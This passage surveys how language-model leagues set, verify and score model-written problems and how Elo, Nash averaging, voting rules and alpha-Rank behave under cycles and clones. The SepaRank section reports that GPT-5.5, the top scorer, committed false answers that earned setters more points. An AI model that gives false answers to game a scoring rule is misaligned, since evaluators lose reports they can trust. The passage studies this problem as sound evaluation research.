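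*League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split among eight models that wrote, answered and graded each other's questions. In programming, o3-mini was the second-best solver, but the other models scored highest on its questions. Each model wrote only five programming questions, so this is weak evidence by itself.

The difficulty of the problems also depends heavily on the organisers' instructions. Xu and colleagues had the four strongest author models write problems in a single step, and solvers got 5.1% of them wrong. When the models wrote their own prompts first, the error rate was 9.5%, and the final hardening step raised it to 25.0%. Even with all three steps, 39% of the valid problems in the main league were solved by every solver, so those problems did not separate the solvers.

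Xu and colleagues argue that the league will stay difficult because stronger newcomers write harder problems. They report that 27.6% of problems by the two strongest newcomers defeated at least one of the three previous best solvers, compared with 8.0% of problems by the other models. The paper bases the 27.6% figure on 275 problems, which is hard to reconcile with two models writing 30 each.

The SKATE results suggest that strong setters may not be necessary. Gould and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 questions written by four weaker models. Sonnet 4 ranked above Sonnet 3.5, and the order stayed the same after both joined and set their own questions. This is probably easier with code prediction than with most subjects, because a model can write a program that it can't trace and get the answer by running it. Code prediction also limits what SKATE can test, since any model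 that can run code solves every question immediately.

### Wrong answers and setters who must solve their own questions

Outside code prediction, the setter may get its own answer wrong. In MathDuels, Kimi K2.5 wrote a problem that required counting the subsets of the whole numbers from 1 to 12 in which no two members differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. It gave the answer as 199, but the correct answer is 98. The verifier corrected it because most solvers had found 98. DeepSeek V3.2 made a similar mistake on a problem that 15 of 17 solvers got right.

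Without a correction, an author could gain from such errors, because a problem with a wrong answer key looks extremely hard. If the author's answer was wrong, MathDuels therefore counts the problem towards the author's writing rating as no harder than the average of the problems the author answered correctly. It drops ill-posed problems without penalizing the author.

GPT-5.4, the verifier, was also a contestant and the best solver in the league. If it misunderstands a problem when solving it, it may well make the same mistake when verifying it. Xu and colleagues repeated the check on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier. The two models agreed on whether to keep a problem 97.5% of the time, and they chose the same answer for 99.4% of the problems both kept. Their answers differed on two problems, and each model was wrong once. Errors this rare could hardly change the ranking much,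 although Gemini was also a leading contestant.

ZeroSumEval's MathQuiz has no verifier. Khan and colleagues describe software that draws a random whole number up to 1,000 and tells one model, the setter, to write a question with that answer. The software then removes the number from the setter's context and asks the setter to solve the question. The opponent sees the question only if the setter gets the original number. In one game the number was 439, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the smallest prime above 400 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 6 and 5 when divided by 7. Claude solved it, and Llama 3.1 405B then failed after several attempts.

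The rule excludes most nonsense, because a setter has about a one in 1,000 chance of guessing the number. But a wrong answer can still pass the check if the setter makes the same mistake when writing the question and when solving it. An opponent that solves the question correctly will then lose.

The rule also makes hard questions rare. Opponents answered wrongly in fewer than 10% of MathQuiz games. In PyJail, where the setter has to break into its own guarded function, models did so less than 2% of the time. Results in these games therefore measure whether a model can pass its own check more than how well its opponent handles a difficult challenge.

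SWE-Duel combines a self-check with evidence from running code. Minn and colleagues split the setter's work into three sessions with no shared memory. In the first, the agent adds a feature. In the second, it hides a bug and writes tests that must pass on the clean version and fail on the altered one, which shows that the bug changes the program's behaviour. In the third, the same agent sees only what an opponent will see and has to repair the bug. If the agent fails to produce a valid task in five attempts, the opponent gets the point. Minn and colleagues accept that this limits tasks to bugs that the agent setting them can find.

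### Questions that suit the setter

Requiring setters to solve their own questions can give them an advantage on those questions. Gould and colleagues compared each model's success on its own questions with everyone else's, first using all the questions and then using only those the setter had answered correctly more than 55% of the time. In the second comparison, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 all did best, relative to the others, on questions they had set themselves, and Sonnet 3.5 came close. Claude Haiku 3.5 was left out because none of its questions met the threshold.

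Gould and colleagues conclude that models can write questions that favour themselves. But some of the effect must come from the filter, because keeping only the questions that a model answered well raises its average score even if it wrote them at random. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models can identify their own strengths and write questions to suit them.

The result still matters for leagues, because a rule like MathQuiz's applies the same kind of filter. It discards questions that the setter can't answer and keeps those that the setter can answer but the opponent can't, including questions on some narrow topic that the setter's training happened to cover. How much this distorts a ranking depends on the scoring. In SKATE, the setter also answers its own question, so a question that favours the setter can raise its rating directly. MathDuels excludes models' attempts at their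 own problems, but a model with an unusual specialty can still earn a high writing rating.

Models showed little sign of targeting particular opponents. In an experiment with four models, Gould and colleagues varied what setters could see, from nothing to every earlier question and every player's score on it, and the ranking barely changed. However, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 wrote harder questions as the six-model game went on, and Gould and colleagues expect stronger models to make better use of information about earlier questions and scores.

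### Recycled problems

A setter can also take a problem from its training data, unchanged or with new numbers. Khan and colleagues argue that MathQuiz penalises this automatically, because the opponent has probably memorised the same problem. That is plausible for famous problems, which both models will have seen many times, but the argument fails when their training data differ. A problem from a source that only the setter has read is likely to give it an advantage, and the setter will easily pass the requirement to solve it.

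The random target number probably does more to prevent exact copying, since few stored problems have 439 as their answer, but it does little against task contamination. The question about primes and remainders is a standard exercise, so a model trained on many like it has an advantage in both writing and solving such questions.

MathDuels also has many recycled types of problem. One problem by Claude Opus 4.6 was to find the probability that the first king in a shuffled deck comes before the second queen, given that it comes before the first jack. Every solver got it right. Xu and colleagues found that weaker problem writers often produced textbook exercises like this, while stronger ones imposed conditions that forced the solver to find an approach first. A recycled problem that all the solvers get right earns its writer a low writing rating, so the scoring discourages the most common kind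 of recycling. But it can't distinguish an original hard problem from an obscure one that the model has memorized.

Guo and colleagues checked their league's questions against existing benchmarks. On average, the mathematics questions shared about 5% of their five-word sequences with a pool of 9,322 benchmark problems, and similarity in meaning was also low. This is fair evidence that the models weren't paraphrasing those benchmarks. But Guo and colleagues didn't compare the questions with the textbooks, forums and competition archives that are also in the models' training data.

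They also found that in 22 of 280 mathematics responses (7.9%), a model wrongly treated a new question as a classic one and applied the remembered method. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 tried to rewrite an infinite series as a product, which works for the Riemann zeta function but not for the series in the question. Guo and colleagues take such cases as a sign that their league can expose memorised answering. But the 7.9% includes only cases where memory led to a mistake. When a remembered method fit the question, the model got the points, and nobody could easily tell that it had recalled the method instead of working it out.

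### Private information and unanswerable questions

Some questions are hard only because the setter knows something that the solver can't. The simplest example is "What number am I thinking of?" A setter can also multiply two huge primes and ask for the factors, which the solver has no practical way to find. Making the setter commit to an answer in advance doesn't rule out such questions, because the setter's answer is correct.

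In *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026) try to remove the reward for such questions. A post based on the paper, *How to Measure Intelligence Beyond Human Scale?*, describes their scoring rule, SepaRank. The setter writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer. Each solver gives a probability that the answer is yes, and the setter's score rises with the variance of these probabilities. If nobody can know the answer, sensible solvers will all say 50%, and the setter scores zero. If three solvers say 90% and two say 10%, the variance is about 0.15 and the setter gets a good score.

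The argument depends on solvers recognising when they don't know the answer. In a trial with 11 models, GPT-4o mini leaned towards the wrong answer 40% of the time while remaining confident. Its average squared error was 0.388, worse than the 0.25 it would have had by always saying 50%. When solvers like this compete, an unanswerable question can still produce a spread of probabilities and reward the model that wrote it.

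SepaRank also has no judge, so solvers earn points for predicting the answer the setter committed to, whether or not it is true. In the version of the trial where setters wrote programs, 87% of the committed answers matched the program's output. The false ones earned setters 2.4 times as much as the true ones, perhaps because some solvers worked out the real output while others expected a trick. GPT-5.5 had the best score and was the least honest setter. In another version, where solvers could see who had set each question, Kimi K2.7 answered a question about the current year by predicting the setter's usual answer, whatever the truth. The rule removes much of the reward for unanswerable questions, but it partly turns the contest into guessing when an opponent is lying.

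### When a bank of questions becomes a fixed test

What happens to questions after a model writes them matters just as much for contamination. Minn and colleagues say that SWE-Duel has no content that could leak in advance, but they created and checked all of a setter's tasks before its matches and stored them in a bank. Every opponent of that setter then faced the same tasks. This makes comparisons fairer and saves a great deal of computing, but the tasks already exist when a new model joins later.

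The bank has at most 165 tasks, about a third as many as SWE-bench Verified. The tournament had 11 entrants and 50 matches of 30 turns on 15 repositories, which works out at one task per entrant per repository. The repositories are public projects such as Flask, a popular Python web framework, so the models were probably trained on most of the surrounding code.

Gemini 3.1 Pro joined after the other ten had finished and played five of them, using their stored tasks. It had come out in February 2026, months before the experiments, so it can't have trained on those tasks. A model trained a year later could have, if the tasks had leaked or the organisers had published them. The software that Minn and colleagues distribute already contains one validated challenge per repository, with a response, for testing the installation. A few public samples may not harm the ranking, but releasing all the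 tasks would turn them into an ordinary public benchmark.

Stored tasks also stop getting harder. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, repaired 98.3% of the bugs it reviewed, so the current tasks leave little room for a better solver to score higher. Newer models can write harder tasks. Within one model family, the newest version's tasks defeated a fixed solver 42.9% of the time, compared with 4.0% for an older version's tasks. But the league benefits only if organisers keep adding new tasks and retire the old ones.

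Guo and colleagues keep a record of past questions and make a model write another if its new question is too similar to one of them. This keeps a league's questions from repeating, but developers can still train on questions that are already public.

Organisers could test for leaks by having the existing entrants write new tasks under the same rules. If a newcomer did much better on an entrant's old tasks than on its new ones, and models that predate the old tasks showed no such gap, the newcomer had probably been exposed to the old tasks. This test requires the existing entrants to remain available, and developers may withdraw commercial models.

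## Why a rating depends on who else is playing

A model's rating depends partly on which other models take part, even if no entrant has trained on the league's games or questions. Much of this dependence is harmless, but sometimes a new entrant reverses the order of two existing models even though neither plays differently. This can happen because one number per player can't describe every pattern of results.

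### When a relative scale is harmless

In Game Arena's chess league, DeepSeek V3.2 has the lowest rating, zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 has the next lowest, 122. If the organisers dropped DeepSeek, and the Elo formula describes the other results well, Haiku's rating would become zero and every other rating would also fall by about 122 points. The gaps between the remaining models, and therefore the predicted results, would stay the same.

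When strong models join, the existing ones win a smaller share of their games. This is also harmless as long as the formula holds, because the ratings correct for the harder opposition and the gaps between them don't change.

The formula assumes transitivity, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. It also makes a stronger assumption about how large A's advantage over C must be. To see this, turn each win rate $p$ into the rating lead that would produce it:

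$$L = 400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Under the formula, a 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of 147 points and a 90% win rate to a lead of 382. Leads must add up, so if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must lead C by 294 points and beat C 84% of the time. Results with this property are called additive. If A instead beats C 90% of the time, the results are transitive but not additive, and no set of ratings can reproduce all three win rates.

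### Three players in a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. Every player wins 90% of its games against one opponent and 10% against the other, so all three score 0.5 on average. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives them equal ratings and predicts a 50% chance of winning in every pairing, which is wrong by 40 percentage points each time. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) also use rock-paper-scissors in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* to show that Elo ratings have no predictive power in a purely cyclic game.

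Next, two clones of A enter. They beat B and lose to C as often as A does, and the three copies score evenly against one another. In a round-robin, C now beats each of the three copies 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, so its average score is (3 × 0.9 + 0.1) / 4, or 0.7. B beats C 90% of the time and each copy of A 10% of the time, so its average score is 0.3.

| Player | Score in a field of three | Score with two clones of A | Rating with two clones of A |
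|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | +120 |
| A (each copy) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | −120 |

C is now the clear leader and B is last, though no player has changed. B still beats C 90% of the time, even though the 241-point gap between their ratings predicts that C would win 80% of their games. Adding copies of B instead would have put A on top, and adding copies of C would have put B on top. As the number of As grows, C's score approaches 0.9 and B's approaches 0.1, because nearly all their games are against A.

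Fitting a rating model to the results doesn't solve this problem. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted total score equals its actual total. In a round-robin with equal numbers of games, Elo therefore ranks the players in the same order as their average scores. Some researchers have designed ratings that don't change when copies of a player are added, including Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Deviation Ratings*.

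A league can end up with clones, or near-copies, without anyone intending it, although a developer could also enter them deliberately. Leagues often include several models from one company, and MathDuels entered some models twice. If such entrants play alike, a model that beats their style gets credit for it several times.

A rating's dependence on the other entrants can also reward overfitting. A developer who tunes a model to beat opponent A will gain more in a league with three copies of A than in a league with one, and will lose the extra gain when the extra copies leave. The model's rating would change with the entry list while its ability stayed the same.

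Some orderings don't depend on who else is playing. If one model scores at least as well as another against every possible opponent, including in the games between the two of them, its average will be at least as high in any round-robin. B and C can swap places only because neither meets this condition, since C does better against A and B wins the games between them. An organiser with the full payoff matrix can look for pairs that do meet it by comparing rows, at least for the opponents already in the league.

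### The transitive and cyclic parts of a payoff matrix

Balduzzi and colleagues showed how to separate what a one-number rating can describe from what it must leave out. Their method starts by turning every win rate in the payoff matrix into a lead, as above. Each player's transitive rating is its average lead over the whole field, counting a lead of zero over itself:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L_{ij}$$

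Here $L_{ij}$ is player $i$'s lead over player $j$, and $n$ is the number of players. The transitive part of a pairing is the difference between the two ratings, $r_i - r_j$. The cyclic part is the rest of the lead, $L_{ij} - (r_i - r_j)$.

In the field of three, each player leads one opponent by 382 points and trails the other by 382. Each player's average lead is therefore zero, and the results are entirely cyclic. Adding the two clones of A changes C's average lead to +153 and B's to −153. The pairings then split into transitive and cyclic parts as follows.

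| Pairing | Actual lead | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | +382 | +153 | +229 |
| C over A | +382 | +153 | +229 |
| B over C | +382 | −305 | +687 |

The transitive ratings differ slightly from the fitted ratings of plus and minus 120, because they average leads while the fitted ratings match total scores. Both have the fault of putting C well ahead of B, so the cyclic part has to be very large to make up for it.

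The cyclic parts in the table add up to 1,145 points, the same total as without the clones. Adding players never changes this total, because the transitive parts cancel out around any loop of players. The cycle therefore depends only on the three players, but their transitive ratings also depend on who else is playing, so a positive transitive rating for C doesn't show that C has a general skill that B lacks.

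Real programs can produce the same kind of error. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at eight Go programs, including an older program called Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. The first version used a network that estimates who is winning, and the second used a network that proposes moves. The first beat the second in 70% of games, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to all eight programs gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings, making the second version a 59% favourite over the first and the first a 58% favourite over Zen.

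### Ratings that depend on the schedule

The clones changed the ratings by changing how often each player met A's style of play. An uneven schedule can do the same without new entrants. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, proved that unless the win rates fit the Elo formula exactly, at least two schedules lead the same players to different final ratings.

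Their proof uses schedules with just enough pairings to connect everyone. If B plays A and C, but A and C never meet, A is rated 382 points above B and B 382 points above C, which puts A 764 points above C. The ratings then predict that A would beat C about 99% of the time, when in fact A would win 10%. Leaving out the games between A and B instead puts B first, and leaving out those between B and C puts C first. The organiser of this small league could therefore make any of the three players the winner by cancelling one pairing.

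A milder imbalance also changes the ratings. If all three pairings take place but A and B play each other twice as often as the other pairs do, A's rating rises to about +57, B's falls to about −57, and C's is zero. Playing more games on the same schedule would not correct this. Hamilton and colleagues also proved that every fixed schedule has exactly one set of final ratings, provided that its games link all the players. A league can therefore produce stable ratings that still depend on its choice of pairings.

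The theorem also covers transitive results that aren't additive. In one of Hamilton and colleagues' test cases, three players choose only between rock and scissors, and a coin toss settles ties. They pick rock 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. The first beats the second 70% of the time, the second beats the third 70% of the time, and the first beats the third 90% of the time. These results are transitive, but they are the same non-additive results as in the earlier example, so the size of the rating gaps depends on who plays whom.

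Game Arena's round-robin avoids uneven schedules, but it is expensive, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues want a scheduler that assigns more games to closely matched models and fewer to lopsided pairings. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), a poker league with 17 models, already takes a similar approach with newcomers, tending to match them with established models whose ratings are close to theirs or still uncertain. In SWE-Duel, Gemini 3.1 Pro entered late and met only half of its possible opponents.

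These schedules save computing and do little harm when the results are close to additive. When the results aren't, a model's rating partly reflects which opponents the scheduler picked. Organisers can remove much of the problem by weighting every pairing equally when they fit the ratings, however many games it had, but this doesn't help with pairings that were never played.

### Wrong favourites without a cycle

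Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) found in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that Elo can put players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. In their example, player 1 beats both of the others by a small margin, and player 2 beats player 3 by a large one. Suppose the win rate is 55% in the close matchups and 90% in the lopsided one. The average scores are then 0.55 for player 1, 0.675 for player 2 and 0.275 for player 3. Elo places player 2 about 63 points above player 1 and predicts that player 2 will win 59% of the games between them, but player 2 actually wins 45%.

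If player 3 left, player 1 would move into first place, so a weak entrant with no chance of winning the league can decide who does. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which one agent beats both of its rivals more often than not but only ties for first place on Elo.

Bertrand and colleagues treat such results as failures of Elo, because they think the player who beats everyone should come first. That's reasonable if the ratings are meant to predict who would win a match between the top two. But player 2 scores more points against this field, and an organiser who wants to reward that isn't making a mistake. Either way, Elo's prediction that player 2 would beat player 1 is wrong.

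Clones can also make the predictions less accurate without changing the order. In another example from Lanctot and colleagues, the strongest of three agents beats the middle one 55% of the time, the middle one beats the weakest 52% of the time, and the strongest beats the weakest 90% of the time. With one copy of each, fitted ratings predict about 78% for that last pairing. With ten copies of the middle agent, they predict 63%, though the strongest agent still ranks first. The strongest and weakest agents now play most of their games against the middle one, with fairly similar results, so their ratings move closer together.

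### Ten models at poker

Poker is a good place to look for these effects because much of a player's profit comes from opponents' mistakes. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) introduced Game Arena's poker league in February 2026 to test how well models handle risk and adapt to opponents' styles. Ten models played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each played about 180,000 hands, split equally among its nine opponents.

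Models could study their opponents' revealed cards. Their instructions in the prompt, which professional poker players helped write, were to start from game-theory-optimal play and depart from it to exploit an opponent's tendencies. In a two-player game like this one, game-theory-optimal play means a Nash equilibrium strategy, which at least breaks even on average against any opponent if the players alternate seats. Departing from it can win more from a weak player, but a strong player can exploit the departure.

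The league ranks models by profit, measured in big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand, and both players start every hand with chips worth 100 big blinds. The table also shows how often each model raised when it was first to act, and how often it folded to an opponent's opening raise.

| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands (95% interval) | Opened with a raise | Folded to an opening raise |
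|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 (40 to 54) | 92% | 8% |
| o3 | +29.7 (22 to 38) | 87% | 22% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 (15 to 39) | 95% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 (12 to 24) | 88% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 (6 to 20) | 89% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 (0 to 12) | 72% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 (−18 to −2) | 79% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 (−19 to −11) | 53% | 44% |
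| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 (−27 to −10) | 84% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 (−103 to −87) | 98% | 21% |

GPT-5 mini accounts for 68% of the net losses. Because one model's loss is another's gain, the other nine models averaged a profit of about 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands. Without GPT-5 mini, their average would have been zero. Its presence could also affect their order, because the nine models did not gain equally from its losses.

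Grok 4 probably benefited more than most from the mix of opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the most lopsided result in the league, but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute its high profit to large margins in the pairings that suited it. An average of +27.1 big blinds per 100 hands over nine pairings could, in principle, come from winning 244 per 100 hands against one opponent and breaking even with the other eight.

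### Chips or matches

The ranking by chips also differs from one based on matches won. GPT-5.2 comes first either way, since it won 57% to 76% of its matches against every opponent. That gives it nine winning records, while o3 had seven, an even split with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a loss to GPT-5.2. Grok 4 had three winning records and GPT-5 mini had two, so these four models won 21 of the 45 pairings. If only one pairing was tied, the other six models won 23, or almost four each. Grok 4, which ranked third by chips, would therefore have ranked fifth at best by pairings won.

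GPT-5 mini came last in the league by a huge margin, but it had winning records against two models, one of which came first in Game Arena's chess. It beat Gemini 3 Flash in 55% of matches and Gemini 3 Pro in 65%.

Playing styles are a likely explanation. GPT-5 mini raised with almost every hand, and Gemini 3 Pro folded to 44% of the opening raises it faced. At those average rates, GPT-5 mini would win one big blind uncontested in about 21 of every 100 hands. These small, steady gains could be enough to win most short matches. Other models folded less and could take advantage when GPT-5 mini raised with poor cards.

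Counting matches and counting chips can give opposite results because the amount won or lost varies so much between matches. A player who wins nine matches by five big blinds each and loses the tenth by 100 has won 90% of the matches but is down 55 big blinds. Such losses happen easily in no-limit poker, where a player can bet everything on one hand. Grok 4 seems to have had the opposite pattern, with frequent small losses and fewer but larger wins. It re-raised 57% of opening raises, over 20 percentage points more than any other model, and re-raising tends to produce larger pots.

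Chips are the better measure for finding the model that makes the most money at this table, and the prompt told the models to maximise their expected winnings. Matches are better for measuring how often one model beats another, because one very weak opponent can contribute at most one pairing to the total. But even a match-based ranking depends on the field if it averages win rates. With enough copies of GPT-5 mini in the league, Grok 4's average would approach 90%, while GPT-5.2 didn't win more than 76% against anyone. Grok 4 would then rank above GPT-5.2 despite losing to it head to head.

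None of this requires a cycle. GPT-5 mini's wins over Gemini 3 Pro would be part of one if Gemini 3 Pro had a winning record against any of the seven models that beat GPT-5 mini. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report checking for cycles only in Werewolf, where they found none across 31,472 games, and where Elo, two voting methods and the league's own rating all produced the same ranking. But random samples of only 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, so an apparent cycle in a small league may be due to chance.

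### Another league, another order

Poker rankings can change a lot when several things change at once, as they did between Game Arena and the Vals AI league. GPT-5.2 came first in both, but Gemini 3 Flash was sixth in Game Arena and third in the Vals AI league. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, ninth in Game Arena, finished only slightly behind GPT-5.2 in the Vals AI league.

Not all of this can be attributed to the different field, because Vals AI's format, prompts and software also differ. Vals AI seats ten models at a table, lets them keep their winnings and losses from hand to hand, and rates them on their final chip counts and the order in which they went broke. The number of players alone could explain much of Gemini 3 Flash's rise. Vals AI describes it as succeeding with a cautious style, and folding weak hands is usually sensible against nine opponents because one of them probably has something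 better. Against a single opponent who raises with nearly everything, folding those hands loses a blind each time.

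## Rating rules that allow for cycles and duplicates

Several alternatives to Elo and Bradley-Terry weight opponents differently, and some guarantee that adding copies of an entrant doesn't affect the ratings. These alternatives also have drawbacks, and under all of them a rating still depends on who else is playing.

### What clone invariance guarantees

Marris and colleagues call a rating rule clone-invariant if adding a copy that gets the same results as an existing entrant in every possible matchup always gives the copy the original's rating and leaves all existing ratings unchanged. Bradley-Terry ratings fail this test in the earlier cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because two copies of A were enough to put C first and B last.

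A clone-invariant rule's guarantee covers only exact copies. An entrant with a new strategy can still change every entrant's rating. In a table built from 40 games per pairing, even two entries of the same model would rarely have identical results, so the guarantee holds only approximately in a real league.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a clone-invariant rule called Nash averaging. It starts from the payoff matrix, with each win rate turned into a rating lead as before. It treats this matrix as a game between two managers, who each pick one entrant without seeing the other's choice and may pick at random with fixed probabilities. Each manager's payoff is their entrant's lead over the other's. In a Nash equilibrium of this game, each manager uses a mixture of entrants that no single entrant leads on average.

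There may be several such mixtures. Nash averaging uses the one with the highest entropy, which means the one that spreads probability most evenly. An entrant's rating is its average lead over opponents drawn from that mixture:

$$r_i = \sum_j p_j L_{ij}$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of entrant $j$ in the mixture, and $L_{ij}$ is entrant $i$'s lead over it. The transitive rating in the last section uses the same formula with equal probabilities for every entrant.

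In the three-player cycle, each winner leads by 382 points. A manager who picked A too often would lose to one who picked C, and overusing B or C could be exploited in the same way, so the only equilibrium is to pick each player one third of the time. C's rating is then 382/3 for its lead over A, minus 382/3 for trailing B, which is zero. A and B also get zero.

With the two clones added, the three copies of A can split A's third in any proportion without giving the other manager an advantage, and the maximum-entropy rule gives them a ninth each. C's rating is 3 × 382/9 − 382/3, which is still zero. B's sum is the same with the signs reversed, and each copy of A leads B and trails C by equal amounts. All five entrants are therefore rated zero, whereas equal weights would put C at +153 and B at −153.

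If the results are additive, the equilibrium contains only the strongest entrant, or entrants if several tie for strongest. Every other entrant's rating is how far it trails the strongest, so the order is the same as under Elo.

### When a newcomer decides the order

Suppose a new entrant, D, joins A, B and C and beats them 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. Both managers should now always pick D. The ratings become 0 for D, −70 for A, −147 for B and −241 for C. If D had instead beaten C 60% of the time and A 80%, C would be second and A last. The results among A, B and C have not changed, but their order now depends entirely on how they do against D. A developer who tuned C only to do well against D could move it from last place to second.

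This concentration can also hide lopsided results. In the earlier example based on Bertrand and colleagues' work, player 1 beats both rivals 55% of the time and player 2 beats player 3 90% of the time. Unlike Elo, Nash averaging puts player 1 first. But it rates players 2 and 3 equally, at −35, because they do equally well against player 1.

Lanctot and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They used a version of Nash averaging in which one manager picks agents and the other picks tasks that are hard for those agents. With eight game-playing programs and 54 Atari games, four programs tied for first, and only four games had any weight. They then added human scores and a program that moved at random. The human scores tied for first with three of the four previous leaders. Four games again had weight, but only one was the same as before.

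They also tried it on AgentBench, which has eight tasks and results for 25 language models. About 87% of the weight went to web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 didn't come first, and GPT-4 tied overall with GPT-3.5 Turbo. All nine voting methods they tried ranked GPT-4 first.

The method normally produces ties like these. In the head-to-head version, every entrant in the equilibrium has a rating of exactly zero, because a manager would stop picking any entrant that did worse. A tie is a fair description of a true cycle, but it's less useful when it depends on a small part of the data.

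### A change of two games in forty

Small changes in the results can also cause large jumps in the ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues give an abstract example, restated here as a league with 40 games per pairing. P beats Q 33–7, Q beats R 33–7, and P and R are almost even.

If R beats P 21–19, the three form a cycle and all are rated zero. If P beats R 21–19 instead, P beats everyone and is alone in the equilibrium. R's rating is then −17 and Q's is −269. Changing the results of two games between P and R therefore lowers Q's rating by 269 points and ranks Q below R, even though Q beat R 33–7.

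Bradley-Terry ratings barely change. P rises from about +72 to +86, R falls by the same amount, and Q stays at zero. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can jump. They prove only that a mixture that was unbeatable before a small change in the results remains almost unbeatable afterwards. This does little to help an organiser who has to publish a ranking based on noisy results.

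Near-copies can be less of a problem. Suppose a new version of A has the same results as A against B and C but beats the old version 55% of the time. The new version takes over the old one's third of the equilibrium, the old version's rating falls to about −12, and B and C stay at zero.

### Counting games as votes

Lanctot and colleagues instead treat evaluation as an election. The entrants are the candidates, and each game or task is a voter that ranks them. The method uses only who finished ahead of whom, so the organiser can combine tasks with different scoring scales, but a narrow win counts as much as a decisive one.

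Copeland's method gives an entrant one point for every opponent it beats in most of their games and half a point for every tie. An entrant that beats all the others always comes first. The method is easy to compute, but it isn't clone-invariant. In the three-player cycle, everyone has one point. After the two clones of A join, C has three points for beating the three copies of A, each copy has two, and B has one, which is the same misleading order that Elo gives.

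Ranked Pairs goes through the pairings from the most lopsided to the closest and keeps each result unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. Suppose A beats B 95% of the time, B beats C 90% and C beats A 85%. The method keeps the first two results and drops the third, so the order is A, B, C. Copies of A would all rank above B and C, and B would still rank above C. Clones therefore don't change the order, but only because the method ignores C's 85% win rate against A. When all the margins are equal, as in the original cycle, the method needs a tie-breaking rule.

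Maximal lotteries are closer to Nash averaging. The organiser subtracts losses from wins for each pairing, solves the managers' game using these margins instead of leads, and reports the equilibrium probabilities. In the original cycle, each entrant gets a probability of one third. When clones of A enter, they share A's third, and B and C keep theirs. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners and solve the game again for the rest.

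They favour this method partly because it also guarantees that if two separate sets of games have the same winner, the combined set has that winner too. No deterministic voting rule can guarantee this and also always choose an entrant that beats all the others. Maximal lotteries can do both because they assign probabilities to the entrants. But they are also sensitive to close results. In the league of P, Q and R, the same two games would change the lottery from 48% P, 4% Q and 48% R to 100% P.

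The rule with the best guarantees isn't necessarily the best at predicting games. Lanctot and colleagues tested rating rules on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game. They used each rule to rank the human players from most of the games, then compared the ranking with the finishing order in 3,000 others, repeating this with 50 random splits. Although clones can distort Copeland's rankings, it made the fewest errors, significantly fewer than Elo. A maximal lottery would have needed a table of about 2.8 billion cells for the 52,958 players.

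### alpha-Rank

Nash averaging rates entrants by their results against an equilibrium. alpha-Rank rates them using a process in which entrants keep replacing one another, and Marris and colleagues describe the rating as an entrant's share of that process's long-run distribution. In the simplest version, a random challenger replaces the current champion if it usually beats it, and an entrant's rating is the share of time it spends as champion. The input is again the table of payoffs, and the method also works for games with more than two players.

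alpha-Rank can represent a cycle, but it is not clone-invariant. In the three-player cycle, each player is champion a third of the time. If two clones of A are added, three players can replace B as champion, but only one can replace C or any copy of A. C is therefore champion three sevenths of the time, and B and the three copies of A are each champion one seventh of the time.

The table shows how the rules rate the field with three copies of A.

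| Rule | Each copy of A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0 | −120 | +120 |
| Nash averaging | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Maximal lottery | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| alpha-Rank, simplest version | 1/7 | 1/7 | 3/7 |

### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games. Other games can have many equilibria that give different ratings, and choosing the one with the highest entropy no longer solves the problem, because adding a clone can change which one that is.

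Marris and colleagues avoid this by using a different kind of equilibrium, called a coarse correlated equilibrium. A referee draws a combination of choices, one for each player, from a known distribution, and no player could gain on average by committing in advance to a single choice instead. A choice's deviation rating is the average gain from committing to it. The rating is never above zero, and a very negative rating means that committing to the choice would greatly reduce the player's average payoff.

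Many distributions can satisfy this condition. The algorithm finds one that makes the largest gain as small as possible, fixes the ratings of the choices that reach that limit, and repeats this for the rest. Each step is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Marris and colleagues proved that the ratings always exist, are unique and are clone-invariant for any number of players. They also proved that a choice that does at least as well as another in every situation never gets a lower rating. In the two-player games that Nash averaging covers, the two methods give the same ratings, apart from a constant.

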